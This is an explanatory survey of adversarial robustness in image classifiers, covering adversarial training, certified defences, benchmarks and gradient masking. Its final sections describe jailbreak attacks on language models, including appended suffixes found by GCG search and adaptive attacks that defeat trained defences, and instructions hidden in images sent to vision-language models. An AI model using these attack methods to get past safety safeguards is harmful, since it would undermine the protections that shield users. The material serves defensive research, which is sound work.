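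Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% for TRADES, against 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues later found that the older method reached 56.8% when stopped early, while TRADES fell to 49.4% when trained to the end. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from when training stopped. The best figures for both methods are slightly too high, because the researchers used the test images, rather than a separate set, to choose which version of each model to keep.

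### Why more data help

A gap in performance between training images and new images suggests a shortage of data, and theory supports this. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies an artificial task with two classes, each scattered around its own average image. In the setting it considers, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs many more. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), robustness to attacks with an L-infinity budget requires at least on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of values in each image. For 3,072 values, √d is about 55, although the bound leaves out a constant factor.

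The linear example suggests why. A classifier estimated from one image has a random error in every weight. On a clean image, these errors push the margin up and down and mostly cancel. An attack reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the errors add up. Averaging over more examples makes the errors smaller.

Some of the extra images can be unlabelled, because the second term of TRADES compares two predictions of the same network and never uses the correct answer. The images can also be synthetic. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used images from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. With no external dataset, they reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 4.6 points above the previous best. The generated images probably help because the network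 sees each image less often and has less chance to memorise it.

Diffusion models can also help shape how a classifier represents images internally. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to bring its representations closer to those of a diffusion model, which are already partly robust. This consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets and settings tested.

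## What does adversarial training guarantee?

Adversarial training guarantees nothing for a deep network. It usually makes the network much harder to attack, but it does not prove that any particular image is safe within the budget. Other methods can prove this, but all of them reduce accuracy, increase computing time or do both.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

The aim of adversarial training is a low loss under the worst allowed perturbation, but the inner search finds only a strong one. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out how the quantities compare:

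loss under an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ upper bound from a verifier

Training lowers the first quantity, but the second can remain high. The same gap affects testing. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and PGD then changes its answer on 25 of those 80. Its accuracy under PGD is 55%. A better attack might cause errors on some of the other 55, but it can't undo the 25 errors PGD found, so the true robust accuracy is at most 55%.

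Empirical robustness is resistance to the attacks somebody has tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's output on a given input. If a verifier proves that 30 of the correctly classified images are robust, the true figure is between 30% and 55%.

A model can be hard to fool without being easy to certify, and vice versa. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier with small margins is easy to certify but also easy to fool.

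Linear classifiers are the exception because their worst case has an exact formula. With two classes and an L-infinity budget, FGSM finds it in one step. Take the earlier classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 0.9. Its answer is safe up to the following distances:

- in L-infinity, 0.9 ÷ (3,072 × 0.01) ≈ 0.029, or about 7.5/255
- in L2, 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × √3,072) ≈ 1.62

This is why a budget of 8/255 was just enough to flip the decision. For such a model, adversarial training minimises the true worst-case loss.

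A deep network has no such formula. Each ReLU, a rule that replaces negative sums with zero, splits the calculation into two cases. If input changes within the budget could put 50 of the ReLUs in either case, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Exact verifiers rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. De Palma writes that verifiers usually fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, even though these networks resist attacks well.

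### Carrying bounds through the layers

A cheaper approach is to calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible result, even if the range is too wide. Interval bound propagation does this one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule, in which each range has a centre and a radius:

new centre = weights × old centre + bias
new radius = absolute weights × old radius

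Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.6 and 0.4, weights 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.1. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

- The centre is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1.
- The radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- The sum therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.6.
- After the ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.6.

The next layer takes this range as its input, and the process repeats up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is guaranteed to be robust on that image.

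Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's output separately, so it can fail to certify a safe image when two neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights as the first and a bias of 1, so that its output lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The margin is the second output minus the first. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on the margin, so the verifier cannot certify the image. But the first output reaches 0.6 only when the second is 1.5. The true lowest margin is 0.5, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

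Convex relaxation keeps some of this connection. For the first neuron, it encloses the possible pairs of sum and output in a triangle instead of a box. The triangle's upper edge limits the output to 0.6 × (sum + 0.4), so a low sum forces a low output. With this limit, the verifier calculates a lowest margin of 0.5 and can certify the image. In larger networks, even this tighter relaxation leaves some slack, which tends to build up from layer to layer.

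Developers can also put these bounds into training, by minimising the verifier's upper bound on the loss instead of the loss under attack. De Palma reports that the loosest bounds, from interval arithmetic, work best for this purpose, apparently because they change more smoothly as the weights change. The resulting networks are easy to verify but less accurate on clean images. Newer methods blend the two objectives:

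training margin = (1 − α) × margin under attack + α × lower bound on the margin

In the example above, an attack that finds the true worst case gives a margin of 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.1, so α = 0.5 gives a blended margin of 0.2. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives training on the bound alone. De Palma improves on such blends by also training the network to match the internal activations of an adversarially trained one, but still describes a gap between certified and empirical robustness.

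### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around a network and proves something about the new classifier. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change this label, where

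R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p₁ is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the top label, or a lower bound on it.
- p₂ is the same probability for the runner-up, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the top label has a probability of at least 0.99. The runner-up then has a probability of at most 0.01. These bounds convert to 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

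The proof considers the network that would be easiest to fool among all those that give the top label to 99% of the noisy copies. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Because σ is 0.5, a perturbation of length 1 moves the image two standard deviations closer to the boundary. The top label's probability falls from Φ(2.33), or 99%, to Φ(0.33), or about 63%, so it still wins the vote. It reaches 50% at a perturbation length of 1.16. The vote alone can't rule out that the real network is this one, so it can't be used to prove a larger radius.

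The proof holds for any network, however large. In practice the network has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy.

The probabilities are estimates. To certify one image, Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies and calculated a lower bound for p₁, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. The software also abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker can disrupt the system with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

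### Networks with limited sensitivity

A third approach limits how much a change in the input can change the network's output. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the whole network can magnify it at most 1,024 times. For an ordinary network this bound is usually far too large to be useful, so developers build layers that cannot magnify a change. The certified L2 radius is then the difference between the top two scores, divided by √2.

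In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network scored its chosen class for a CIFAR-10 image 10.2 above the runner-up, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which implies a lead of only 0.34. A large lead is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the network's sensitivity to input changes is known.

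### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one norm and one budget. In the smoothing example, it covers changes within an L2 radius of 1.16. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can exceed that radius by shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount, which moves the image √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 away in L2. The certificate does not rule out this attack, although the attack may still fail.

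The certificate does cover smaller L-infinity attacks, up to 1.16 ÷ √3,072 ≈ 0.021, or about 5.3/255. On a larger picture with 150,528 values, the same L2 radius guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes of up to about 0.76/255, which is less than one grey level.

The certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. Every image would receive a certificate, but most of the labels would be wrong. The paper also notes that an image can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it, in which case the certificate protects the wrong answer.

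Their argument needs qualifying, because a certificate is informative when the defender knows a limit on how far an attacker can move an image. If the system certifies an incoming image to a radius of 1.16, any clean original within that distance must have the same label, so an attacker who moved the image less than 1.16 cannot have changed the answer. Outside the laboratory, though, a defender seldom knows such a limit. Cullen and colleagues worry that users will take the word "guarantee" as a reason to drop other precautions. They also advise keeping certificates secret, because an attacker can use them to narrow the search for adversarial examples.

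Finally, even if the proof is correct, the program that computes the certificate can get it wrong. Brau and colleagues describe an examination of one published certifier that found errors an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method of estimating a Lipschitz constant is also risky. It approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

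### Certified accuracy in practice

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. The table compares them with the smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues. All radii are in L2.

| Dataset and method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
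|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier from 2019 still has much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters. However, they tested only 500 ImageNet images. Their certificates also relied on random sampling, unlike LipNeXt's, so each had up to a 0.1% chance of being false. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims even better results for smoothing, using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image before classifying it.

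The best empirical accuracies are measured against much larger perturbations than the certified ones. Brau and colleagues put the highest empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%. The earlier record of 70.7%, by Wang and colleagues, was for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker change an image by up to 1.74 in L2 distance. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% is for an L2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14, about a twelfth as far. At 108/255, or 0.42, its certified accuracy falls to 55.8%.

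The methods also differ in how long they take to run. An adversarially trained network needs one pass per image, like an ordinary network, and a Lipschitz-bounded network also produces its certificate in one pass. With smoothing, certifying an ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card, while predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because 100 noisy copies were enough. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to certify nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise approximately, with fewer samples. Even 11 seconds would be too long for a camera that has to recognise a road sign within a fraction of a second.

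### Attempts to certify language models

These methods do not transfer easily to language models. Most language models use attention layers, in which each token's representation depends on its products with other tokens' representations. Because of these products, attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the usual attention-based design, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

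Text also needs a different measure of distance, such as the number of characters or tokens that an attacker changes. SmoothLLM, the first certified defence against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Suppose it uses 11 copies and the alterations have a 70% chance of disabling the jailbreak in each one. The jailbreak then fails in at least six copies about 92% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the defence works about 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

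The certificate therefore depends on how fragile the jailbreak is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally assumes that an attack, which appends a string to a request, fails whenever at least k characters of that string change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. The success rate of real attacks declined exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero. Its replacement certificate is more realistic because it uses success rates measured on known attacks. This also makes the guarantee partly empirical, and it might not hold for a new kind of jailbreak that is less fragile.

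Another approach deletes tokens at random, so that most copies contain few or none of the attacker's changes. Suppose an attacker has changed 5 tokens in a 200-token prompt and each copy keeps 20 tokens. All five changes disappear from about 59% of the copies, so they can affect at most 41% of the votes. If the model would have refused on at least 92% of copies of the original prompt, it still refuses on at least 51% of copies of the changed prompt. This holds for any five changes, however the attacker chose them.

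In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to Llama-3 and also train the model to cope with the missing tokens. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. These percentages were measured under particular attacks and are not certified rates. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed tokens, and someone who rewrites a harmful request from scratch may change every token.

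### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Better algorithms might tighten all these bounds, but two theoretical results suggest limits that no algorithm can remove. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a classifier must lose clean accuracy to become robust. *Kernels, Data & Physics* gives a numerical version in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 90% of the time. Each of a large number d of faint features averages 10/√d times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1.

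With 10,000 faint features, each averages just 0.1 in the direction of the label and is almost useless alone. But the noise in their average is only 0.01, which puts the average ten standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses it is almost never wrong. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label, the average moves from 0.1 to −0.1, and the same classifier is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1.

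A classifier can exceed 90% accuracy on clean data only if it sometimes follows the faint features when they contradict the strong one. An attacker can create that contradiction at will. More training data would not remove this conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, because it remains even for someone who knows the exact probabilities.

However, this result depends on how far the attacker can shift each feature. If the limit is only 0.05, the combined average stays five standard deviations on the correct side, and a classifier using the faint features is both accurate and robust. The conflict between accuracy and robustness also disappears if the strong feature is always right. People can recognise photographs accurately without being misled by faint changes, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs is possible.

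Results with extra data support the same conclusion. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to one CIFAR-10 model's training data, its clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. If the model had already reached an unavoidable trade-off, one figure could have risen only if the other fell. A shortage of data therefore seems to cause at least part of the accuracy loss seen in robust models in practice.

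The second theoretical result, from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, is a proof that on an artificial task, a model needs more training examples to be robust than to be accurate on unaltered inputs. The proof holds for every training algorithm and every type of model, so neither a better attack during training nor a larger network can remove the need for more data on that task. Experiments in the same paper showed a similar gap on standard image datasets.

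The main reply is that the size of the gap depends on the data. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes one explanation in terms of signal and noise. If each class differs from the midpoint between them by 0.1 in each value and the attacker can remove 0.05, half the signal remains, and detecting it in the same noise takes roughly four times as many examples as it would without an attack. If the attacker can remove only 0.01, it takes about a quarter more. The theorem also covers only the number of examples, not their cost, and unlabelled or generated images are much cheaper than labelled photographs. But adding such images brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

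## How robust have image models become?

The best image classifier now labels about 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker adds small perturbations, up from about 44% for the method that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Both figures are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They were measured by running attacks, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

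*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its top entry for CIFAR-10 is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table compares this network with some earlier entries and an ordinary network.

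| CIFAR-10 network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Extra photographs, larger network | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Diffusion images (Wang and colleagues) | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Revised network design | 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
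| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The figure for Mądry and colleagues comes from a 2020 edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. Zhang and colleagues had measured the same method at 47% with a weaker attack. TRADES exceeded 47% in 2019, although some readers may know that figure as a practical limit for adversarial training.

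On ImageNet, the leaderboard allows perturbations only half as large, up to 4/255, because the task is harder. The top network has a robust accuracy of 59.7% and a clean accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 29.2% and 62.6% for an entry from 2019. The runner-up is 0.12 points behind, a difference of six images in a test of 5,000, so the order of the top two means little.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The 2024 network was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) listed the rankings. The leaderboard covers only models that researchers submit, so a better network may exist, but two years is a long time for this leaderboard to go without a new leader.

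### The cost in clean accuracy

The table's gap of about one point in clean accuracy, 93.7% for the leader against 94.8% for the ordinary network in the first row, may understate how much accuracy is lost to robustness. The leader is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, while the ordinary network was not.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made a fairer comparison. He took 186 robust models from RobustBench and looked up the accuracy of ordinary networks with the same design, or a closely related one where nobody had published a figure. The robust models were less accurate on clean images by the following averages:

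- 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255
- 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5
- 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten
- 8.5 points on ImageNet

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, which is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design. Matching models by design also ignores differences in training data. Many robust models learned from extra images, which raises their clean accuracy, so adversarial training itself may lower it by more than the matched figures suggest.

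Combining networks recovers some of the lost accuracy. One RobustBench entry mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, reaching 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary network in the table, and its robust accuracy is only four points below the leader's. However, it requires running two large networks on every image.

### Defences that only look robust

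An attack can fail even when a network is not robust. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 5, 3 and 1 for an image, and its developer multiplies every score by 100. The order of the scores stays the same, so every image keeps its label, and the same perturbations change that label. But the runner-up's probability drops from about 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The top label's probability is then exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. PGD has no direction to follow, and a developer who tests only with PGD will conclude that the network is robust.

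This is called gradient masking. Rounding the pixel values has a similar effect, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Randomness inside the network masks the gradient by changing its direction on each run. Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step training, is an unintended form of masking.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests, and got past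 all of them.

A good adaptive attack takes skill and time, and no two are alike, which makes defences hard to compare. AutoAttack is the standard substitute. Its four attacks fail in different ways:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss.
- The second does the same with a loss built from differences between scores. For the scores 5, 3 and 1 it uses (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves this ratio at 0.5, so the trick described above does not work.
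- The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- The fourth ignores gradients altogether. It tries random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that help.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, which lowers many published figures. The leaderboard lists one network by Rice and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 58%, which AutoAttack cut to 53.4%. The 2020 edition of RobustBench lists four defences that fell much further, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Two had appeared at major conferences.

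A defence can also pass a fixed test because it happens to defeat those four attacks and no others. Croce and colleagues therefore accept only networks whose gradients are not generally zero, whose output does not depend on chance, and which do not run their own optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude randomised smoothing, although its guarantee is genuine. Croce and colleagues also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

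That policy may explain why two sources disagree about the record. Bunzel names a modified version of the 2024 network as the most robust, at 75.3%, but RobustBench's later table lists the same model second, at 73.1%. Small differences in testing also matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks, and its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. A half-point improvement measured with a different test setup is therefore weak evidence that a model is more robust.

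### What more computing power buys

The networks near the top of the leaderboard are large and expensive to train, which raises the question of whether developers could reach 90% or 100% by spending more. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and several other settings, and trained some of the networks with a million generated images. They then sorted the runs by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, took the best result at each level, and fitted a curve:

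robust accuracy = C × (training operations)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise a network from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times the computation. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

The extrapolation is fragile, however. The exponent is rounded, and if its true value were 0.015, the factor of 20 million would fall to about 75,000. The study also has no confidence intervals. By 2023, other researchers had already reached 71% with far less than 20 million times the computation by changing the training data and the design of the network. The curve is better read as a measure of how much computation improves robustness when the method stays much the same. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that generated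 data, the choice of loss and the size of the network were the most useful settings for predicting robustness.

They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One published recipe had a reported robust accuracy of 63.6%, but their implementation reached only 59.9%, even after they checked the original code. They could not identify the cause of the 3.7-point gap, so some of the differences between leaderboard entries may come from details that the papers never describe.

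Bartoldson and colleagues gave more weight to the data. They trained WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven sources of differing realism. In simplified form, their model of the results is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

- N is the number of weights in the network.
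- D is the number of training images.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. More realistic images make it smaller.

Because of the first two terms, enlarging only the network or only the dataset is wasteful. If the network is already large, the first term is small and further growth hardly reduces the total. With realistic images, it worked best to increase both at about the same rate, so that ten times the computation was used for roughly three times the weights and three times the images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly found that, in one family of networks, adding images without enlarging the network eventually stopped improving certified accuracy.

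Wang and colleagues had reached 70.7% with a network of 267 million weights. With the same training budget, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% by training a smaller network, of 79 million weights, on more data. They then set the record of 73.7% with a larger budget.

But the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfectly realistic images and unlimited computation. Getting near that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The record network took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion beyond anything they trained, and the exact ceiling is uncertain. The diminishing returns within the range they tested are much better supported and agree with the results of Debenedetti and colleagues.

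### When the attack changes what people see

A ceiling below 100% on accuracy under attack would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and changing every pixel value by 8/255 can sometimes make a blurry horse look more like a dog.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. It also misclassified about 632 of these without any attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled every attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

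On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the clean versions. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7.3% of the full test set, were invalid. About 39% of these were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the participants made the same mistake. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

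Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. This gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.5% on the whole test, very close to the ceiling their curve predicts. They conclude that the benchmark is flawed, because it penalises networks for failing on images that people also misread. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

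The match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. Three colleagues are a small sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The participants also got roughly a tenth of the clean versions wrong, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Nor does 90.5% measure human robustness, because the images were designed to fool the network. An attacker who could compute gradients through a human visual system might cause far more errors. The study does establish that a fixed norm allows some changes that alter a picture's meaning, so nobody should expect 100% on this test.

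Sharing some errors with people does not show that robust networks see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion after examining four adversarially trained ImageNet models and then 17 more from RobustBench.

### Attacks outside the training budget

All these figures concern the kind of attack that the networks trained against. The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows what can happen with other kinds. It started with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 0.9, and adversarial training against L-infinity attacks left it with 300 such weights and a margin of 0.6. An attacker needs at least the following change to flip its answer:

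| Type of change | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The same small shift to every value (L-infinity) | 7.5/255 | 51/255 |
| Total distance moved (L2) | 1.62 | 3.46 |
| Values rewritten from one extreme to the other | 90 | 60 |

Robustness to L-infinity attacks rises almost sevenfold, and robustness to L2 attacks about doubles. But the classifier now depends on fewer inputs, so it is easier to fool by replacing a few values outright, as a sticker does. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that increasing robustness under one norm can reduce it under another.

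Adversarially trained networks can do worse than ordinary ones on foggy images. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, unlike the changes used in L-infinity training.

Across a wider set of distortions, including noise and blur, adversarial training usually helps on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network averages 73.5% accuracy. Networks trained with one 2021 method average 82.8% when trained against L-infinity attacks and 88.2% when trained against L2 attacks, although they are also larger and had extra data. On ImageNet the benefit can disappear, with one adversarially trained network averaging 36.1% and an ordinary one 39.5%. Training methods aimed at these distortions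 lead the tables for both datasets, so a developer who mainly worries about fog and dirty lenses would do better with those methods.

As noted earlier, slight rotations can fool a network hardened against pixel noise, and Radanliev and colleagues report that a vertical shift of three pixels can too. Developers usually respond by including rotated and shifted images in training, or by searching for the worst rotation the way PGD searches for the worst noise. They can also choose a network design that responds predictably to rotated objects.

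Patches are harder to defend against. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5% of a 224-by-224 picture, but it can change the picture by up to 87 in L2 distance. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a change of only about 6, even when every pixel is altered. A network adversarially trained within that budget has therefore not been trained on anything like a patch.

Physical attacks are harder to carry out, because a sticker has to work through a real camera, in changing light and from several angles, but some still succeed. Radanliev and colleagues write that printed patches can lower accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, though they cite no studies for this figure. They recommend training on simulated stickers and changes of viewpoint, and checking the camera against other evidence. The car's software can treat a reading as suspect if radar detects a flat sign where the camera shows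 open road, or if the classification changes from stop sign to speed limit sign for three frames and then back. Such checks do not depend on a norm, but they require a second sensor or a series of images. Radanliev and colleagues do not think any single layer of defence is enough.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Many vision-language models use a separate network, called an image encoder, to convert a picture into lists of numbers that the language layers can process. A popular choice is the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to produce similar lists for a photograph and its caption. If an attacker can control the encoder's output with faint changes to the pixels, every model built on that encoder is exposed.

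Training such a large system adversarially from the start would be very expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step nine times as costly, and their record network for tiny pictures already used about a fortieth of the computation that they estimate for Llama-7B, a language model. Researchers therefore fine-tune only the encoder. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites several methods of this kind, including Robust CLIP and Sim-CLIP. Robust CLIP starts with a copy of the original encoder and trains it to minimise

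the largest distance between the copy's output for the perturbed image and the original's output for the clean image

This requires no labels. It also keeps the copy's outputs close to those that the language layers were trained on, so a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. Later work extends the approach to CLIP's text encoder, which attackers can target by changing the wording of its input. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) have also used robust CLIP encoders to measure how similar two images look. A good measure of this kind might eventually replace norms in benchmarks and exclude attacks that change a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog.

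A robust encoder defends perception and can also block instructions hidden in faint changes to a photograph. If these changes barely alter the encoder's output, the language layers receive almost the same numbers as they would for the clean photograph, and the instruction never reaches them. As with a classifier, the protection covers only changes within the perturbation budget. It does not stop an instruction written in plain letters on a sign in the photograph, because the encoder should represent those letters accurately. The language layers then have to treat the letters as part of the scene instead of as an order.

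## Does adversarial training protect language models?

Adversarial training makes a language model much harder to jailbreak with attacks like those it trained on, but usually makes it somewhat less helpful. It offers much less protection against an attacker who adapts. Some trained defences that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list failed almost completely once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

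### What changes with text

An attacker can change text only by whole tokens, so they cannot follow a gradient in tiny steps, as PGD does on an image. The token listed after "dog" in a model's vocabulary may be an unrelated word.

In one common threat model, the attacker can append a fixed number of tokens to a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token suffixes. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest token replacements and then runs the model to test them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix. By comparison, seven-step PGD on an image needs seven gradient computations.

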